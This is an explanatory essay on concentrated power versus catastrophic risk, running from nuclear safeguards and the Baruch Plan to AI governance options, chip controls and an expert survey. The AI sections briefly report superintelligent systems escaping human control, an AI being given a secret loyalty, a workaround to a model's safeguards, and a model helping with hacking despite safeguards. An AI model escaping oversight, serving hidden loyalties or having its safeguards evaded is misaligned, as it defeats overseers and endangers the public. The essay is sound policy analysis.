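The IAEA has around 2,500 staff, of whom a few hundred are inspectors. Its regular budget has recently been a little over €400 million a year, and somewhat more than a third pays for verification. Verification therefore costs about two US cents a year for each person on Earth, compared with the US$140 that Bostrom supposes for the High-tech Panopticon. The difference is so large because the IAEA watches materials that only a small number of facilities handle.

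Iraq showed the weakness of checking only what a government declares. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same complex and at sites the inspectors had never seen. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. It responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information, access to more places at short notice, and the right to collect dust that may contain traces of secret work. More than 140 countries have accepted these more intrusive inspections.

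The agency failed in a different way in North Korea. In 1992 it analysed samples there and concluded that the government had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea then refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites, expelled them in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had detected the violation more than a decade before the test, but it could only report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions or the use of force.

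More intrusive inspections could therefore have helped in Iraq but not in North Korea, where the problem was a lack of enforcement power. Safeguards also don't cover the total of about 12,000 nuclear warheads that nine states still have.

### The Baruch Plan

Nuclear control could have been far more centralized. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written in March 1946 by a group of American advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, argued that inspection alone would fail. The same mines and enrichment plants can supply both reactors and bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. If an international authority owned every uranium mine and every dangerous plant, inspectors wouldn't have to guess, because it would be a violation for anyone else to have such a mine or plant.

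The report also proposed to spread the authority's plants among several countries. A government that wanted bombs would have to seize a plant openly, and other governments could respond by seizing the ones on their own territory. Cheating would still have been possible under this system, but other governments would have had plenty of warning.

Such an authority would have been worldwide, permanent and very powerful within one industry. Ordinary people would hardly have noticed it, since few of them have any interest in uranium mining. Governments, however, would have given up control of an important new source of energy and the chance to build the most powerful weapon in the world.

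Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls afterwards. It also objected to losing its veto in an organization where most members sided with the Americans. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

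The order of the steps would have been a serious problem even if both governments had wanted the final result. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Smaller, alternating steps, such as handing over bombs one at a time, might have reduced the danger to each side, but the Americans would still have known how to build more. Stalin was also determined to have a bomb of his own, so probably no version of the plan would have succeeded.

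### One dominant state

If governments won't agree on a solution, one of them might become strong enough to impose one. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some people wanted it to use this advantage. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control, if necessary by threatening war.

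The United States could not safely impose its will with its nuclear monopoly alone. In mid-1946 it had only nine bombs, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. A state might need overwhelming superiority in every important kind of force to impose its will without a terrible war. Rivals would see it building that superiority and have a reason to attack first, so the attempt to prevent a nuclear war could start one.

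A dominant state could act quickly because it wouldn't have to persuade anyone. It could also prevent arms races and force other states to police dangerous laboratories. But even if it intervened only in emergencies, everyone else would be free only as long as it allowed, and it would decide what counted as an emergency. It would still need a way to find lone attackers on its own territory.

### Monitoring everyone

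Universal monitoring is the most concentrated arrangement, because it covers all matters across the whole world, in extreme depth and for an indefinite period. The number of people or bodies who share that power could still vary. With structured transparency, several independent bodies might have to consent before anyone saw a recording, although this would be hard to arrange if the police had only minutes to act.

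Bostrom points out that encryption would not protect people from such a system, because cameras would capture everything they typed and read. He also thinks a society might arrive at this arrangement without consciously choosing it. Collecting data about everyone could gradually become easier and more convenient, until the Panopticon was only a small further step away.

Universal monitoring could stop attackers who need nothing unusual, which no narrower arrangement can do. But it would not prevent wars between states and might make them worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. A government that could watch everyone would presumably be even better at all three.

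### Unions without a ruler

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney draws on the republican tradition to argue that anarchy and hierarchy are both dangerous, because people need protection from one another and from an unrestrained ruler. He calls the alternative to both "negarchy", an arrangement in which the members bind one another so that none of them can dominate the rest. He thinks people too often assume that a ruler is the only alternative to anarchy.

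Technology determines how large such an arrangement has to be. When armies moved on foot, distant countries could safely ignore each other. As weapons gained range and power, anarchy became intolerable over larger areas, and nuclear missiles made it intolerable across the whole planet. Deudney accepts that this calls for some kind of government on a world scale, but he doesn't think it calls for a world state. Countries could jointly restrain the most dangerous weapons and leave most other powers with their national governments.

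Deudney's main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to make war or foreign treaties on their own, but they kept their militias and most of their powers. The federal army was small, and several branches of government had to agree on important decisions. Deudney regards this as neither a single state nor an ordinary alliance. The union ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. It also protected slavery for most of its existence, which shows that a union can prevent its members from dominating one another and still allow them to dominate the people they govern.

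Argentina and Brazil provide a smaller, more successful example. Both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1991 they set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. Each country has a strong interest in doing the job properly. Pettit would presumably approve, since neither government can interfere with the other at will.

The usual objection is that such unions act slowly, because every safeguard against tyranny can also cause delay. If an urgent measure needs every member's agreement, and each member has an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing in time, the chance of success is about 60 per cent with ten members and about 0.006 per cent with 190. Real negotiations can take decades, and Bostrom adds that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

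Majority voting removes much of this problem. With the same 190 members and a two-thirds rule, success would be almost certain. The Montreal Protocol has such a rule, but only for substances its members have already agreed to control. A union could apply the same idea to emergencies. For example, it could let a few members stop a suspicious shipment for three days, but require a large majority to hold it longer.

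That would work for shipments and factories, but it would not let a union find a lone attacker in a kitchen. Each member would therefore still have to police its own population while the others checked that it did. The union could cut off trade with a country that refused to join, but if that failed, it would have to use force or tolerate the danger.

### Why the last part of a risk costs the most to remove

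The arrangements concentrate more power as they try to stop attackers who are harder to find, and the burden can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people would make 100 attempts to build a biological weapon. Most would order what they need from a well-known company, a few would find an obscure supplier, and one would manage without a supplier.

| Measure | People monitored | Attempts stopped | Extra people monitored per extra attempt stopped |
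|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by the main suppliers | 500,000 | 90 | About 5,600 |
| Screening by every supplier | 2 million | 99 | About 170,000 |
| Monitoring everyone | 8 billion | 99.9 | About 8.9 billion |

Each further measure reduces the risk by less and imposes a greater burden. If the attempts together carried a 5 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe, and each was equally likely to succeed, the first measure would cut the risk to 0.5 per cent and the second to 0.05 per cent. Monitoring everyone would cut it by another 0.045 percentage points. In the earlier break-even test, the new powers added a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of tyranny, more than twice the reduction from monitoring everyone.

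Someone who cares about the very long term may answer that even a 0.05 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe is too high, because it amounts to a 39 per cent chance over a thousand years. But a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of tyranny amounts to a 63 per cent chance over the same period. People who want to eliminate the remaining risk of catastrophe therefore need a system that is extremely unlikely to become tyrannical, and nobody has yet shown how to build one.

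Searching for the last attacker is also less accurate. A method that wrongly flags one innocent person in a million will flag about 8,000 innocent people worldwide, however many attackers there are. That is 80 innocent suspects per attacker if there are 100 attackers, and 8,000 if there is only one. The remaining attackers are also likely to be the most careful, since the careless ones have already been caught.

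Most governments may join a treaty because it suits them, and some others will join for money or access to trade. The last government may give in only to force. Consent can therefore be enough for a rule that covers 95 per cent of countries, but a rule that must cover all of them may require a power that can defeat any state in the world.

This doesn't apply to every kind of protection. Clean air reduces infections equally whether an attacker is careful or careless, and it works in countries whose governments refuse to cooperate, if people there install the filters. Such protection can remove some of the remaining risk that policing could remove only by severely restricting liberty.

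### Where each type of vulnerability falls

Bostrom thinks policing alone could stabilize some vulnerabilities, global governance alone could stabilize others, and still others would require both. The examples above suggest a more detailed answer.

| Vulnerability | Whom the arrangement must restrain | Least concentrated arrangement that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Type-0: accidental devastation | A few laboratories or projects | Independent review before dangerous experiments |
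| Type-2b: many small harms | Firms and households, through their governments | A treaty with trade penalties |
| Type-1 with a choke point | Suppliers and their customers | Screening and licensing in every country |
| Type-2a: powerful actors with an incentive to attack | A few governments | Mutual inspection, or joint control of the weapons |
| Type-1 without a choke point or defence | Everyone | Universal monitoring, with a way to compel unwilling states |

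Type-0 hazards need the least intrusion, because only a few organizations can run experiments large enough to threaten civilization by accident. But the reviewers must be independent, and their decision must apply everywhere, or a less cautious laboratory will go ahead with the experiment. They must also recognize the danger, which no amount of power can guarantee.

For most Type-2b vulnerabilities, governments can act after the fact. Emissions take years to reach a dangerous level, so Bostrom thinks governments can tolerate a few polluters escaping and penalize the rest later. It is harder to stop governments from leaving the costly cuts to other countries. That may require an authority with real power over states, but such an authority would have little reason to watch people at home.

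He describes one exception, a "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join and so keeps growing. If an invention made mobs or criminal organizations much easier to expand, people would join for ordinary reasons such as fear or money, and punishment afterwards would come too late. States might then need much stronger surveillance, even though almost everyone involved could be deterred.

Addressing Type-2a vulnerabilities requires power over governments, which is why they come so far down the table despite having little to do with private life. The amount of power needed depends mainly on how easily others can see a violation and how quickly it gives the violator an advantage. If a government needs years and large factories to break an agreement, mutual inspection may be enough. If it can secretly gain a decisive advantage within weeks, other governments may not trust anything less than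 joint control of the technology, and they would have to agree on who moves first, the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan.

The most extreme remedy, in which every state must monitor its people whether it wants to or not, is needed only for a Type-1 vulnerability with no choke point and no affordable defence. An example is a pathogen that anyone could make and that could kill billions after one release. If the pathogen required an ingredient that only a few factories could make, governments could control those factories instead of monitoring everyone.

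## Advanced AI: few holders or many

Most of the hazards discussed so far require either finding hidden attackers or restraining governments. Advanced AI could make both more urgent. It may give small groups abilities that only experts or states have had, first in hacking and perhaps later in biology. The laboratory trial with novices, however, found that mid-2025 models had little effect. AI could also make control cheaper for rulers, since software could replace the millions of officers that the Panopticon might need.

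People who want few holders of advanced AI mostly fear that attackers would misuse it, while those who want many holders mostly fear that a few would abuse their power. Others worry that nobody will be able to control the most advanced systems. If so, whether anyone builds them matters more than who does. The table compares four arrangements on the five dimensions of concentration.

| Arrangement | Matters covered | Territory | Depth of intrusion | Hands | Duration |
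|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | All the most advanced AI and its uses | One country, perhaps later the world | Depends on what the government does with it | One government | Until rivals catch up, or permanently |
| A few supervised companies | The strongest models | The home country and its customers | Some monitoring of users | Several companies and a government | As long as the companies keep their lead |
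| An enforced halt | Building and running the most advanced AI | The world | Inspection of data centres and chip factories | Many governments | Possibly decades |
| Wide release with defences | A few dangerous materials | Wherever governments agree | Little | Anyone with suitable computers | Permanent, since nobody can recall a published model |

### One national project

Supporters of a single project often compare it to the Manhattan Project. A US congressional commission recommended such a programme in 2024 to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that at least matches the most capable people at every kind of mental work. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarizes the reasoning: superintelligence might give its owner a decisive military advantage, so a race is inevitable and relying on cooperation may be dangerously naive.

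A merger could also make AI safer. American companies would no longer race one another, and the project would have the best security the government can provide. Pooling the companies' chips could lengthen the United States' lead over China. If the lead grew from six months to 12, the project could spend most of a year testing its systems and still finish first.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, finds most of these advantages uncertain in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American models, or blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could slow the project, and a government that had created it to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. A single project would have fewer systems to protect, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought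 therefore expects a single project to be better at keeping AI from weak groups than from the Chinese government.

The main objection is that the project itself would have too much power. No other Western organization would have comparable systems, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice if somebody had given the AI a secret loyalty. The government could write limits into the project's charter, or let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But the charter would constrain the project only if somebody could enforce it, because the project would have no rival that could take its customers if it treated the public badly. For this reason, Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it is very unsure.

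The case for a project also assumes that racing serves a country's own interests. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct this assumption as a prisoner's dilemma. The first two rows of the table show their illustrative scores for one country. Racing gives a country the higher score whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if neither raced.

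| One country's choice | Other country refrains | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Refrain, counting added dangers | 3 | −2 |
| Race, counting added dangers | 2 | −1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing also endangers the winner. A hurried developer might lose control of its AI, someone inside the winning country might misuse it, and a rival that expected to lose might start a war. The last two rows include these dangers using invented numbers, subtracting 2 points from each country if one races and 3 if both do.

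With these numbers, racing is now better only if the other country is more than 50 per cent likely to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would race even if it knew that its rival wasn't racing, but here the only reason to race is mistrust, which inspections can reduce.

This depends on the size of the danger. If racing alone added less than 1 point of danger for the country doing it, racing would still be tempting. Advocates of racing also argue that researchers learn to control powerful AI mainly by working with it, so a slower pace would delay progress on safety too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is therefore most convincing to people who already think a hurried developer could easily lose control.

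### A few supervised companies

The present situation is closest to a few companies under light government supervision. Competing companies have the skill to test one another's systems and a reason to expose faults, and the government doesn't own the models. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) is fairly favourable to an arrangement in which one country leads but several companies within it share the power. It also recommends that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier, which would make it harder for one developer to stage a coup.

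Regulators know much less about advanced AI than the companies they supervise. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (Asawa and Gonzalez, June 2026) argues that regulation will fail if nearly all the expertise stays inside the leading laboratories. The companies may be sincere when they warn about dangerous models, but rules based on their warnings could also shut out competitors. Outside testing doesn't solve this problem, because the companies still decide who may test a model, what the testers may examine and how much they may publish.

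Asawa and Gonzalez propose permanent non-profit institutions that would do advanced AI research, train independent experts and advise governments. They reject the choice between trusting a few private laboratories and releasing powerful models without safeguards as a "false dichotomy". The institutions could study a company's model in detail without publishing it, and the company could not simply withdraw their access. Medicine is a partial precedent, since a company develops a drug but regulators and outside researchers help decide whether it is safe.

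This would make supervision better informed, and it seems worth doing under almost any arrangement. Asawa and Gonzalez admit it is still a sketch. They want governments, companies and philanthropists to pay for the institutions, so the people under scrutiny would be among the funders. Independent experts would also have no power of their own to stop a company or government that ignored them.

The voluntary accord that the White House signed with six technology companies in September 2026 promises internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 began inside leading developers, so having few holders did not prevent accidents.

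### An off switch and a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect the first superintelligent systems to escape human control by default, whoever builds them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments could later use it to begin a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that might last for decades while researchers learned how to make such systems safe.

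Governments that disagree about whether AI development should stop might still agree that they should be *able* to stop it, and the same controls would help against terrorists. An off switch is also a power over machines rather than people, and it is held in reserve until needed.

Barnett and Scher rate several scenarios for four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war and harmful lock-in. They rate an American national project high for every danger except misuse, and a halt low for every danger except lock-in, which they rate medium. These ratings are their own judgements. Someone who thought developers could probably control superintelligence would see much less benefit in a halt, but the medium rating for lock-in would remain.

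That rating reflects the difficulty of enforcing a halt. The enforcers would have to be able to stop any government from secretly continuing, and the advantage from cheating would be enormous. If they kept the most advanced systems for their own use, the halt would resemble a national project run by several nations. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, which falls far short of inspecting each other's data centres.

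Some countries might slow AI development without an agreement, by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. Barnett and Scher doubt that this arrangement would be stable. Each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to see its progress and damage it.

Making the agreement temporary can reduce the risk of lock-in. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But an expiry date is riskier for a halt than for a satellite network, because if the members failed to renew the halt, everyone might start racing at the same time.

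### Wide release with defences

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model. Publishing weights best meets Pettit's standard of non-domination, because users of such an "open-weight" model don't depend on a company's permission. Outside researchers can also study the model, and competition limits what the leading companies can charge or forbid. Supporters who take catastrophic misuse seriously would combine wide release with defensive acceleration.

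Attackers would get the same models, though, and could remove the safeguards. Barnett and Scher share Huemer's pessimism about defence, especially against biological weapons. Filtering indoor air could weaken this objection, but fitting filters in most of the world's buildings would take years, while attackers could download a model in hours.

Wide release may also spread power less than its supporters hope. Suppose anyone can download a model that does the work of one engineer, and each copy needs one chip. A company with 100,000 chips would gain the work of 100,000 engineers, while someone with one chip would gain the work of one. Training a leading model also takes more money than most organizations have. As Asawa and Gonzalez point out, releasing only weaker models would avoid the safety problem but leave the power with the companies that own the strongest ones.

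### How long exclusive possession lasts

People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. The time open-weight models take to catch up roughly indicates how long a few developers can keep a capability to themselves. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

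Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier, scores 153.5. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which was also released before Kimi K2.6, scores 157.7. A lag of a few months can therefore leave a sizeable difference in capability.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models on its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI warned that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

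The gap remains in some areas. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a newer test by AISI and its American counterpart. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, was better at offensive hacking than earlier open-weight models but far behind the leading American ones. It could not manage the hardest levels of a test based on 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with the attacks it was capable of.

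Other estimates of the lag vary. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds a lag of only 3.4 months for the open-weight model GLM-5.2, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the true lag is closer to eight months. All these figures would change if the companies that publish their best models stopped.

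Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that keeping a capability from spreading takes ever more intrusive control as it becomes cheaper. She would rather accept that it will spread, and thinks society should make better use of the time between its first appearance and its wider spread to prepare. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

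A buffer of a few months is much more useful against hacking than against an engineered disease, unless general protection is already in place. Suppose AI can find 90 per cent of the 100 flaws in the earlier example. If attackers get the AI first, they can exploit 90 flaws. If defenders get it first and repair everything they find, attackers who later use the same AI will find only about nine of the remaining ten. Four months may be enough to repair a lot of important software, but the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine took 326 days, or nearly 11 months.

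### Why models alone are not enough

A developer that keeps its model weights secret can still lose its exclusive capability, because someone else can train a similar model. To keep the capability exclusive for much longer, governments would also have to control the chips that others need for training.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are the easiest part of AI to control. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialized chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Governments can count chips and prevent people from obtaining them, and only a few companies can design and make the best ones. Data, algorithms and finished models are far easier to copy. In this respect, chips resemble the enriched uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors monitor.

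Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of chips, mandatory reports of large training runs, and technical limits on how many chips can work together. Another option is to require several parties to consent before anyone can begin a risky training run, which would divide control over such runs. The chip supply chain already divides control to some extent, since Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan all provide essential parts of it. Sastry and colleagues also warn that chip controls could threaten privacy and centralize power. They want governments to exempt small-scale computing from the controls and review them periodically.

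The exemption would become harder to keep as algorithms improved. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every 8.4 months. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 70 in five years. The estimate is very uncertain. Its plausible range is 5.3 to 13 months, so the run could need anywhere from about four chips to 400, but even 400 would be much easier to hide than 10,000.

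This is a serious problem for Felix's proposal, which presents early control of AI as a way to avoid mass surveillance. Inspecting a few dozen data centres does little harm to anyone's liberty. But to keep the same capability exclusive for many years, the authority would have to inspect smaller and smaller users, or stop researchers from discovering and sharing better algorithms. Early control might stay mild only if it is meant to gain time to build defences.

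Chip controls could still help chip owners stay ahead, since whoever has the most chips can probably build the strongest systems. That lead could let a few holders dominate everyone else, because domination depends on having more capability than other people. But the holders might still fail to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, who could cause a catastrophe without matching the holders' capability. The best remaining argument for the holders' lead is that stronger systems could help find and stop those attackers, but only if the holders use the systems for the public's benefit.

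### Who decides on access

Some developers now offer the public a restricted model and reserve the most dangerous abilities for selected users. Anthropic launched two models in June 2026. According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), anyone could use Fable 5, but only partners in the company's Glasswing programme could use Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Fable 5 safeguards against misuse for hacking and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

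A few days later, the US government overruled these arrangements. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says an order arrived at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic cut off all its customers to ensure it complied. It said the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but thought the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

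This account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small. The company described the order as a misunderstanding and released a newer version of Fable in September. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

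On Pettit's view, the power that the episode revealed matters most. The company could decide who used its strongest model, and the government could stop the company at a few hours' notice. Foreign users were in the weakest position, since the order targeted them and they could not vote for the government that issued it. This control is far milder than the Panopticon, but it would matter much more if people came to depend on AI for their work or their defence.

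Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. That would protect users much better from arbitrary decisions. A slow process would be dangerous if a flaw really allowed serious attacks, so the law could let officials suspend a model for a few days and require them to justify any longer suspension to an independent body.

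### How experts compare the two dangers

The best recent evidence on how experts compare misuse with concentrated power comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

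The experts considered 24 risks for the following five years, and each answered most questions only about the risks within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming that current practices continued, and again assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

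| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralization |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of catastrophe, current practices | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | 15.1–27.5% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Average chance with pragmatic measures | 12% | 11% |
| Experts who named it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

The confidence intervals for the two risks overlap almost completely, so they are practically tied. The experts expected pragmatic measures to reduce the danger from weapons slightly more than the danger from power centralization. One expert said power centralization may be the hardest risk to reduce, because the organizations that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

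The percentages are less reliable than the comparison. The participants were experts on AI risks rather than forecasters with a good record, and people who worry about these risks may have been more likely to take part. A 21 per cent chance over five years is about 4.6 per cent a year, close to the higher baseline in the earlier break-even test, but a million deaths is only 1/1,200 of Bostrom's threshold, and US$100 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of world output. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths, which produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

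The two categories are also hard to compare. Weapons and cyberattacks includes attacks by states as well as by small groups, and power centralization includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is much less serious than permanent tyranny. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their levels of harm may not match across categories. They suggest that an authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, concentrated power would be much more dangerous than weapons and cyberattacks even where the percentages are equal.

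The experts also did not say how much of one risk they would accept to reduce the other. Taken at face value, though, their estimates suggest that reducing one risk would do little good if it substantially raised the other. Suppose a measure halved the risk from weapons, from 21 to 10.5 per cent, but raised the risk from centralization by half, from 18 to 27 per cent. The expected number of catastrophes over five years would fall only from 0.39 to 0.375, and people would be better off without the measure if a catastrophe from centralization was more than a sixth worse than one from weapons.
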